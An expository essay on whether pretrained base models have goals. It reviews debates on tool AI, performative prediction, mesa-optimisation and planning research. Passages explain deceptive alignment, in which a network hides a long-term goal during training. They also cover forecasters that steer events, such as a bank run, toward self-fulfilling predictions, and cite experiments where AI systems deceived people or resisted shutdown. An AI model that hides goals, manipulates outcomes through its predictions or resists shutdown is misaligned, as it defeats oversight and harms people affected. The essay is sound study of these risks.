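The definition states what it would mean for base models to have no goals, but it is not evidence that they have none. porby thought that training a predictor on very varied text would almost always produce a goal-agnostic system. porby accepted that a network could in principle predict well while having a hidden goal, but thought training was very unlikely to produce such a network.

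### The exchange over "agency by default"

The dispute resumed in 2025 in the comments on *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist about the assistant character that chatbots portray. nostalgebraist had complained that people worried about AI treat the good behaviour of Anthropic's Claude as irrelevant because they always expect the dangerous AIs to come later. One commenter defended the early critics, saying they had never predicted that an AI would try to take over the world while it was too weak to succeed.

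A sceptic who had spent a lot of time reading Yudkowsky and like-minded writers asked for a citation, having found no good reason to expect "agency by default". The phrase meant agency that the makers didn't intend, such as scheming or deliberately underperforming on tests, and excluded agency that companies add on purpose, for instance with scaffolding. The sceptic took the companies' efforts as evidence against agency by default, because something that is hard to produce deliberately should be even harder to produce by accident. This doesn't quite follow, since reliable, useful agency could be hard to build even if a crude and unwanted kind appeared easily.

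The sceptic had a better argument based on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Current AIs make many mistakes, so if they were holding back from a takeover only because they were too weak, some should wrongly conclude that they were strong enough and try. Researchers who study the networks' internals should also find them considering a takeover and rejecting it.

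The defender replied that current AIs have less coherent preferences about the future than most humans do. What would refute part of the critics' view is a superintelligence that could clearly take over and didn't, without its makers having worked hard to ensure this. The sceptic objected that nothing short of superintelligence could then count against the view, although its supporters were happy to cite recent events in its favour. The rules of probability don't allow this. For any hypothesis $H$ and possible observation $E$,

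$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The probability of $H$ today is an average of what it would be after seeing $E$ and after not seeing it, so if seeing $E$ would raise it, not seeing $E$ must lower it. But the drop may be tiny if $H$ barely predicted $E$. The disagreement therefore depends on what the critics had predicted about weak AIs. To settle this, the defender cited Yudkowsky's 2018 comments on imitating humans, but admitted that they didn't address the question directly and that the answer had to be inferred.

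In a different discussion, someone found what looked like a clearer prediction on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky apparently wrote most of. The prediction was that many power-seeking strategies should arise naturally once a "consequentialist agent" has a broad understanding of its situation. But this assumes an agent, so it doesn't apply to a system that isn't one.

Another participant in the 2025 thread explained why agency by default had seemed so plausible to people who thought of future AI as a bigger chess engine. A chess engine searches for winning positions, and clever tactics for capturing pieces emerge that no programmer wrote. A powerful enough search over real-world outcomes could similarly produce unintended agency. Language models may not be doing this, but that doesn't guarantee that later systems won't.

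Much of the evidence in the thread concerned Claude and other assistants. Their behaviour reflects post-training as well as pretraining, so it can't show by itself what pretraining produces. One participant addressed base models directly, saying that agency doesn't become the default as they grow more powerful and that they "may be Tools or Oracles in nature".

### Is a base model Karnofsky's tool?

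Even if base models have no goals, they may not be what Karnofsky had in mind, because he described several other features of tool AI and base models have only some of them.

| Feature | Karnofsky's tool | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | None | None, if the third premise is true |
| Execution | The programmers leave out the step that would carry out the chosen action | There is no such step, so a person or other software must act on the text |
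| Options | It scores possible actions by how well they serve the user's aim, and displays the best | It gives each possible next token a probability, and a plan appears only as sampled text |
| Reasoning | It shows how it reached its recommendation and what the likely effects are | It shows none of its calculation, and any explanation it writes is more predicted text |
| Truth | It reports the result of its calculation, though it may have misread the question | It continues the text in a likely way, whether or not the result is true |

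Base models match Karnofsky's tool well on motive and execution, which is why the comparison appeals to people. The other three features would have let a user check the tool's advice. Suppose someone asks how to treat a bad back. Karnofsky's tool would compare treatments by their expected results and show why one came out ahead. A base model might produce a plausible health-forum reply that includes a folk remedy. Sampling again would give another plausible reply, but it would not rank the two replies by how well their advice works.

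Karnofsky infers that an AI with no motive to trick people won't trick them, but a base model can. If the prompt looks like the start of a fraudulent email, the likely continuation is deceptive, and the model will write it without any wish to deceive because it is portraying a deceptive character.

Transparency is a more mixed case. A base model offers nothing like the readable summary Karnofsky described. However, porby argued that a goal-agnostic model has no motive to disguise its inner workings, which gives researchers a better chance of understanding them with specialised methods. That wouldn't help an ordinary user judge a particular answer.

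### What the argument could refute

If all the premises were true, the argument would refute the claim that capable thought requires goals, in the sense of preferences about the world, at least up to the level of capability that base models have reached. It would not refute the claim that capable thought requires goals in Yudkowsky's looser sense, because pretraining is itself a very strong optimisation process.

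A tool could still be dangerous even if every premise were true. porby, who accepted the third premise more firmly than almost anyone, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that risk to misuse. One of porby's readers added that a system with no wants might be brilliant at inventing new technology but not check for disastrous side effects, because it wouldn't care about them. porby agreed, and classed this as accidental misuse by the people in charge. Another participant in the discussion West started thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety, because a plan good enough to reshape the world is dangerous whoever carries it out.

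One example of a goal-free system shows that such systems are possible, but not that tools are the default path. Addison thought Karnofsky's post had held up fairly well if read narrowly, as denying that AI must be an agent. But Karnofsky had also said that a tool should be our default picture of AGI, and whether that is right depends partly on what developers go on to build.

The prediction that people would turn tools into agents also holds up, and many defenders of the third premise endorse it. The commenter who called base models tools or oracles by nature immediately added that there was a huge economic incentive to build agents out of them, and quoted Sotala's early warning. Addison also expected agents. In April 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in West's discussion, said he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete" five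 years later and nobody had coordinated to prevent agents. Companies now sell models that carry out long series of actions without human intervention, so the prediction has come true well before his deadline.

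## Does training on next-token prediction give a model goals?

Pretraining never rewards a base model for changing the world, because the model's outputs have no effect on the text it has to predict. This is the best reason to accept the vindication argument's third premise, that base models have no goals of their own. It isn't proof, because a model's outputs can end up in the training data of later models, and many different networks, including some with goals, could predict the same text equally well.

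### The pretraining loss

During pretraining, software scores the model with a loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average negative log probability of the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_t$ for the actual token at position $t$, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. The natural logarithm, $\ln$, of a probability below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The sum adds up the losses for the whole text, and dividing by $T$ gives the average. In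 the earlier example, a model assigned "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77, for losses of 0.82 and 0.26 nats and an average of 0.54.

The training text stays the same whatever the model outputs. Suppose the model gives "all" a probability of only 0.01. Its loss on that prediction is large, but the software still moves on to "So long and thanks for all" and scores the next prediction. The model's output can't make later training text easier to predict, so giving up accuracy on one prediction would only raise its loss.

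In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the text that the software grades. Training tries to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response sampled from the model, and $R(x, y)$ is the reward for that response. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the responses the model would produce. Because $\theta$ determines which responses occur, training can raise the average by changing what the model does. In a text adventure with a reward for opening a chest, training would reinforce picking up the key ten moves earlier, since that leads to the reward. A model pretrained on records of the same game would predict that move only if players usually made it at that point.

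### Forecasts that change events

The same loss applies to a single yes-or-no forecast. If an event happens with probability $q$ and the model forecasts $p$, the average cost is

$$C(p, q) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose an event happens 30% of the time. On fixed data, forecasting 0.3 gives an average log loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest possible, while forecasting 0.9 gives 1.64. Now suppose that people act on the forecast, so that publishing it makes the event happen with exactly the published probability. Forecasting 0.9 then gives an average loss of only 0.33 nats.

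| Forecast | Cost if the event happens 30% of the time | Cost if the forecast sets the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 3.23 | 0.06 |

Every forecast in the last column is accurate because it is self-fulfilling. But extreme forecasts receive a smaller penalty, since a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A forecaster scored on the results can therefore improve its score by steering events towards certainty. The score does not favor either outcome, even if the event is a famine.

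Economists worried that forecasts could change what they predict long before anyone applied this concern to AI. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Later scholars answered that a forecast can still come true if it already allows for its own effect, and that such a forecast exists whenever small changes in the forecast have only small effects on the outcome. Researchers now call predictions that affect their own targets performative. These predictions can be self-fulfilling, like forecasts that allow for their own effect, or self-defeating, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers another way.

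*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what a forecaster gains by exploiting its influence on the events it forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect events. The pretraining loss is one of these rules with the sign reversed. The paper shows that the guarantee fails once forecasts do affect events. In its example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published.

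Under the pretraining loss, their formula gives a best-scoring forecast of about 97%, which is not one of the three. Its expected loss is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.33 for an honest 10%. The real chance of a run would then be about 94%, so the AI would have exaggerated the danger and also helped to cause it. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but makes the stakes very uneven. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Chan (2022) had also found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation.

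These results describe what would score best, which a trained system may never find. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about this problem. Its characters debate whether a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask about will start to steer the world with its predictions. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that an ordinary learning algorithm would treat the machine as just another object in the world, with no special awareness that its own output was about to affect events.

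Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that training would favour a version of the machine that found self-fulfilling predictions, because those predictions come true. He and Maxwell had different kinds of training in mind. Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of past cases, which Finnveden agreed probably wouldn't lead to steering. Finnveden meant letting the machine forecast the future and then training it on what happened, which Maxwell thought sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden pointed out that people might do this without noticing the difference, since in both cases they would be training a system to make accurate predictions.

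Even when the training data include events that the forecasts affected, what the forecaster learns depends on how training uses them. Suppose a forecaster has been publishing 0.3 and the event happens 30% of the time. If training treats those results as fixed and fits the forecast to them, the forecast stays at 0.3. If training instead tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scores best after people have reacted, the forecast will end up near 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the first method because it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another. In the bank example, applying this method repeatedly would move an initial forecast of 50% down to 10%, and one of 70% up to 90%. The forecaster could therefore still contribute to a bank run, but only because of its initial forecast.

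### When outputs return as training data

Language models can get into a similar loop. People publish text that a model has written, and developers collect some of it to train the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which a predictive model influences its surroundings and is then retrained on data from them.

Jan Kulveit argued in 2023 that the feedback loop between a model's outputs and its training could turn a pure predictor into something that acts. His argument draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory according to which a brain can reduce its prediction errors either by changing its expectations to fit the world or by acting so that the world fits its expectations. GPT already does the first during training. Kulveit pointed out that it also acts on the world, because people read, copy and respond to what it writes. For now, the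 loop is slow because a model learns about these effects only when developers train a new version. Continuous training would speed it up, and live internet access might too.

In one of Kulveit's examples, a model produces a very good explanation of a formula. People learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, that computation helps it predict those papers and blogs, so training reinforces it. Over many rounds, training could favour computations that make the world's text resemble the model's output.

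Kulveit stressed that a model could have this influence without wanting anything. Vanessa Kosoy described a simple case in the comments on John_Maxwell's post. A predictor has to learn how often A and B happen, and it assumes that its predictions make no difference. In fact, when it predicts A, A follows 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always follows. Each round of predictions produces slightly fewer As than the predictor expected, so it lowers its estimate and predicts A less often. Eventually it predicts only B, and only B happens, even though the predictor never compared a world of As with a world of Bs.

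Whether the loop creates pressure towards steering the world depends on how developers choose their models. Fitting a new model to the latest text works like the method Oesterheld and colleagues recommend, because the text is fixed before training begins. But if a company released many models, waited to see which best predicted the text that followed, and built the next generation from those, it would be selecting models for their effect on the world as well as for their knowledge of it.

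*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule against both kinds of feedback. The rule requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it depends only on a fixed dataset and the model's starting assumptions, so the effects of using a model never influence its training or the choice of its successors. Pretraining a single base model on old documents comes close to meeting this rule, but retraining on text that earlier models influenced is further from meeting it.

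Scaffolding creates a faster loop by feeding a model's outputs back into its next prompt. This loop lets a base model affect events but doesn't train it to do so, because the parameters stay fixed and nothing scores the results. That changes if developers use the results for further training.

It is also unclear how a model trained on old text will behave once its predictions can affect events. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) note in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that such a model's predictions have never influenced its training data, so it has had no incentive to take their effects into account, but it has also never seen a case in which doing so would have been a mistake. Its training text includes many people reasoning about how others will react to a forecast, and the model could apply that reasoning to its own forecasts. If asked for next year's share price, it might look for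 a figure that would come true once traders had seen it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about the past instead, or about a world in which nobody reads the prediction, though they doubt that the second idea would work well.

### A goal that training did not reward

What training rewards and what the trained network computes are separate questions. Imagine one network that only calculates probabilities, and another that has the goal of making all its future predictions accurate and would make the world more predictable if it could. Neither can affect the text during pretraining. They could give identical outputs and so have identical losses, in which case training would not favor the first.

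*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out the general form of this worry by distinguishing what a system has been optimised to do from what it optimises for. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because a person designed it to keep water in a bottle and the cap itself does no searching. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for good parameters. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

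The network's objective may differ from the one used in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. A system that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will score equally well in training. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects, where the second system will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

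Their other example, which Yudkowsky also used in 2008, is human evolution. Natural selection favoured those who passed on their genes, yet people sometimes choose to have no children. This is weak evidence about how likely pretraining is to produce such a mismatch, and the 2019 paper warns that the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny. Evolution is also closer to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, because an animal's actions affect how many offspring it has. However, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Any flexible model, including one trained to predict the next word, might do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising one for every situation.

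In the most worrying version, called deceptive alignment, the network has a long-term goal unrelated to text. It also understands that it is being trained and that training will alter it if it predicts badly, so it predicts as well as it can until it has a chance to pursue its real goal. A low loss can't rule this out, because the network would be trying to achieve one.

The 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues gives several reasons to think that text prediction is less likely than other kinds of training to produce a deceptive network. The main reason is that training tends to find simple solutions. A network that really aimed to satisfy human preferences would need a detailed account of them. A deceptive network could have a simple goal of its own and work out what people wanted only when it needed to please them, which might make it the simpler of the two. Prediction removes most of that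 advantage, because a good predictor already needs a detailed model of the world, and the instruction to predict the next token adds very little complexity.

However, the predictor also needs some assumption about where its text comes from, such as a particular set of websites over a particular period, to make sense of unfamiliar prompts. A deceptive network could instead use whatever assumption served its goal, but it would need a way to measure progress toward that goal, such as tracking the number of paperclips in the world. Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome may depend on whether the predictor's assumption or the deceptive network's measure is easier to specify.

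They give two further reasons. A deceptive network has to understand its own situation, which helps only a little in predicting ordinary text. It must also care about the future, but the loss scores each prediction separately. Neither protection is complete, because knowing how AI companies collect data eventually improves predictions, and a model that predicts people well needs some way of representing long-term plans. Later training could lead the model to use that ability for itself, and they think reinforcement learning makes this especially likely.

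The breadth of the training text probably also makes hidden goals less likely. porby, whose notion of a goal-agnostic system came up earlier, argues in an *FAQ* that a model trained only on chess positions would have much more room for unwanted preferences, since nothing would constrain its behaviour on other inputs. A base model has to predict recipes, court judgments and computer code, and any hidden aim that distorted those predictions would raise its loss. Training would not penalise an aim that had no effect on predictions of ordinary text. Together, these arguments make a hidden goal look unlikely in a base model, but they rely on assumptions about which solutions are simple for a model to learn, which researchers can't yet measure well.

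Goals could also come from the training documents. Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, so they don't consider a fixed dataset sufficient. In their design, software would first rewrite most of the data as records of who claimed what, so that the model learns to explain expressions of desire rather than continue them. They have specified what the software must do but have not built it. Ordinary base models learn from the raw text, and it is debatable whether the drives that appear in their output belong to the models or to the characters they portray.

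### Evidence from trained models

Direct evidence about base models is limited. janus saw no sign of GPT-3 steering towards more predictable text, which counts against a strong and obvious goal of that kind but not against a dormant one. Bengio and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, but most of those experiments used post-trained models.

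The most detailed study of a network's internals also used a post-trained model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list was a palindrome. They looked for a signal that identified the next task before the model began to write the code for it. They found this signal in 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

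Three tokens before the code began, they could turn this signal into a description that matched the coming task, at least partially, over 90% of the time. When they copied the signal from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. So the signal represented the task separately from the particular words needed to carry it out.

It also lasted while the model wrote the code, which was puzzling because a network of this type cannot carry an internal state forward over a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out the goal by comparing the task list in the prompt with the code written so far, then does whatever remains. To test this, they changed what the heads read from the task list partway through a task, and the model switched to a different task.

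The researchers call these states goals because they precede the action, allow different ways of carrying it out and persist until it is finished. Having goals in this sense is much weaker than having preferences about the world. The goals came from the prompt, and a different prompt would have supplied different ones, as expected of a goal-agnostic system. But the experiment doesn't rule out a lasting goal of the model's own, because it tested mainly for goals spelled out in the prompt. A lasting goal would be stored in the parameters and could influence every step without appearing in the prompt.

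## Does predicting text better than humans require planning and agency?

Pretraining never rewards a model for influencing the world, but predicting text well might take so much intelligence that the model also develops planning and goals. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting text can require far more intelligence than any of its writers had. He was responding to the common idea that a model trained on human writing can't become smarter than humans.

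### A harder task than writing

Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page only had to multiply the primes, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict them. Similarly, a page might give the hash of a text, a scrambled string that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, followed by the text itself. To predict the text, the model has to reverse the hash.

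Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A model predicting a news article has to foresee events that the journalist only had to report. To predict a slip that a person makes without trying, it has to know them well enough to tell which slip they will make. It has to predict a rap verse with a fixed amount of computation per token, even if the writer spent an hour on it. In another example, he imagined a person making up nonsense words and a mind that could give the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. That mind could play the person as an actress plays a role, but it would be much smarter than the person. He didn't think GPT-4 was at this level. He concluded that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPT solved it by thinking as humans do. He did not argue that such a predictor would have goals.

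In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano agreed that a predictor could eventually become much smarter than a person. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it. For example, a model could directly forecast how a news story ends, or it could predict the written reasoning of a person working through the question and use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans use. Christiano expected the first kind of thinking to dominate in the limit, but thought AI would transform the world long before then.

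He also doubted that we can infer much about a model from the difficulty of its task. In his analogy, people play rock-paper-scissors after seeing the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But winning a third of the time is not impressive, and GPT-4 is likewise nowhere near perfect prediction.

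Jan Kulveit thought the comparison between the two tasks was wrong. Brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, a friend of his helped find the Higgs particle, which required a human brain to model the output of vast numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that both tasks are unlimited, so people and GPT differ in their data, architecture and resource limits. A predictor with limited resources wouldn't devote much of them to guessing nonsense words. He thought the simplest way to predict systematic human errors would often be to emulate the process that produced them, which is much closer to thinking like a human than Yudkowsky expected.

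Yudkowsky's examples refute the idea that text prediction has a ceiling at human level. One commenter had met skilled Google engineers who believed in that ceiling until they heard about the hashes. But we can't infer from the lack of a ceiling how a particular model, far from perfect, makes its predictions.

### Humans against models

People are bad at next-token prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people play a guessing game on random passages of web text. Players guessed each token, then saw the right answer before guessing the next one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which is about a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took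 about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap arose because players weren't used to tokens, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Goldstein and co-workers in which the gap was smaller. On a podcast transcript, humans scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

Training rewards a model for giving good probabilities, not only good first guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one drawn from a small model, and asked how likely each was. Humans again did worse than small models, though this test was less reliable because players could choose only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at giving calibrated odds.

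So models passed humans at predicting text while they were still much worse at writing a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details no reader would care about. Models also remember far more facts. For this reason, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) warns that a model can beat people at predicting text and still be poor at planning. A superhuman score is therefore weak evidence of planning, and researchers have had to look for it inside the models.

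### Three things "planning" can mean

Imagine someone writing a rhyming couplet for a friend. They might do any of the following:

- Look ahead: they have "rabbit" in mind as the last word before they write the words leading up to it.
- Search: they think through several possible second lines, compare them and keep the best.
- Act for an effect on the world: they choose the line that is most likely to make the friend forgive them.

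In the tool AI debate, agency meant acting to affect the world. A system could look ahead and search very well without having any goals beyond the text, or any goals at all.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a demanding standard for look-ahead. The network must represent a later word in a way that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must lead it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning). Being able to predict a future word from the network's internal activity isn't enough. If a model always printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer could predict many of its later outputs, but the model wouldn't be planning.

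### Preparing for later tokens

The pretraining loss scores each prediction separately, so it may seem that a network has no reason to prepare for any token but the next. However, the results it computes at one position remain available at later positions, where attention heads can read them. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ of a text with $n$ tokens, and let $\theta_i$ be the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. (They are the same parameters everywhere, but it helps to track each use.) The gradient of the total loss, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, is then

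$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at each position. The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ that helps only with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the network computes whatever helps with the next token, and the results happen to help with later tokens too.

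To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" networks with the $j > i$ terms removed. They first used an artificial task in which, at unpredictable moments, the right answer was the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. An ordinary network could work out each sine as its number arrived and add them up when needed. Its error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum came up. Myopic networks had errors of 0.97 to 1.26, and always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26. Networks of this type can therefore learn to pre-cache when the task requires it.

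Predicting real text required much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a network that could see only the current token 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, although its training never rewarded preparation. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the advantage of ordinary training grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues think the larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones can't.

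The difference can also be large in small models. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny networks on simple children's stories, and the myopic ones had a much higher loss (3.29 against 2.53). The myopic networks had learned grammar about as well as the others, so grammar doesn't explain the gap. Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching helps with more complex properties of a text, such as how far into a story a passage comes.

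But pre-caching can consist of recording facts about the past that become useful later, without thinking about what comes next. In another of Rofin and colleagues' tasks, the network had to find which token most often followed "A" in a random list. To do so, it needed to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", which was no help until the list ended. When Rofin and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google, they found that the internal features that mattered most for later predictions were less related to the ability to foresee tokens than the features that helped predict the next token. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

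During pretraining, even a network that pre-caches heavily is preparing to predict text it can't change. It resembles a reader who remembers a clue in case it matters in the last chapter, but who can't change how the book ends.

### Planning a rhyme

When a model generates text, its own words determine what follows, so it could aim for a particular ending. The best-known evidence that models do this comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and co-workers. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They used a second network to break the model's activity down into recognisable features, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model started the second line.

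When Lindsey and co-workers then suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, in which the hunger became a powerful habit (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). The middle of the line changed as well as its last word, which is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. In a test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for another word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that Lindsey and co-workers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, and that they didn't report how strongly they had to intervene.

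The more important limit for the vindication argument is that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model. Pretraining may have taught it to plan rhymes, or later training may have added or strengthened the ability. Hanna and Ameisen give a reason to suspect later training. In pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for a word still receives the correct preceding words, because they come from the document. A model that learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from the words it produced, so training puts more pressure on it to prepare well.

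Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both the base and the instruction-tuned version wherever both were available. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write opening lines for ten families of rhymes, and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of every line. To push a model from one family to another, they added the difference between the average activity for the two, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token:

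$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average activities for lines in the first and second family. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "wing", and the second would normally have ended in "sing". After the push towards words like "night", the second line instead described something bathed in golden light.

This worked in every model when the researchers applied it to the last word of the first line, though less well in the weakest base models. To test for backward planning, they removed the last words of the second lines and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. The completions rhymed with the missing first line more often than chance, so the second lines must have been leading up to the rhyme. They found the same in answers to questions, where pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" made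 it write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. Base models therefore look ahead, though usually less than their instruction-tuned versions, and small ones less than large ones.

Jacopin got a different result in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He looked for a plan at the line break, where Anthropic had found one. When he injected a word there in Gemma 2 2B, the model wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end of the line didn't follow it. He then ran a cleaner test on Gemma with pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. He copied the network's entire state at the line break from one poem into the other. The fourth line the model then wrote took the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference small enough to be chance.

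The two results are compatible, because the last word of the previous line stays in the prompt and a model can use it whenever it needs a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found this in larger, instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, which started the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line only near the end of the second. Replacing that sound made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models rhyme with the new one in at most about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the largest models seldom planned several tokens ahead.

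Size seems to explain much of the remaining disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the line break in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models but not in smaller ones. When Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, including their base versions. The base-model result is the best evidence that pretraining alone can produce the kind of look-ahead Anthropic saw in Claude. None of these experiments included a base model as large as the leading ones, so the results probably understate what pretraining can do.

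### Searching through possible continuations

The evidence for search is weaker. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, which suggests that it was considering two endings, but search would also require following each one to its consequences and comparing them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's activity before its first output revealed about later outputs. For strings generated by a formal grammar, the activity mostly carried information about the next few tokens. In networks trained to find a path, it also carried a lot of information about later steps. These networks had partly worked out the route before producing any output, but they could have done so without comparing alternatives.

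A network also does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how much it can search before producing one. It can search further by writing its reasoning down, because each sentence becomes part of the next input. For example, a base model can continue a document in which an engineer lists four designs and rejects three. The text then contains a search that the network might not have managed in one step. Christiano described this kind of thinking as happening via the prediction of a human.

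### Predicting an expert's next move

Chess illustrates how a system could plan without having the aim the plan serves. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal asked how well an advanced GPT would play if it learned from every human chess game. To predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess. But titotal thought it would still lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win, because it would learn how Carlsen plays rather than how to play best.

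Suppose that in some position players like Carlsen choose move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that C is the strongest. A program built to win would play C, but a predictor gets its lowest average loss, 0.90 nats, by giving the three moves exactly those probabilities. If it put 90% on C and 5% on each of the others, its loss would rise to 2.71. To predict Carlsen's move when he plays White, it may have to work out why A and B look attractive, including what he expects Black to reply, but it uses the result to forecast his choice, including his mistakes. On the next move it does the same for Black, who wants the opposite outcome. If the network had adopted White's aim, it would predict Black badly.

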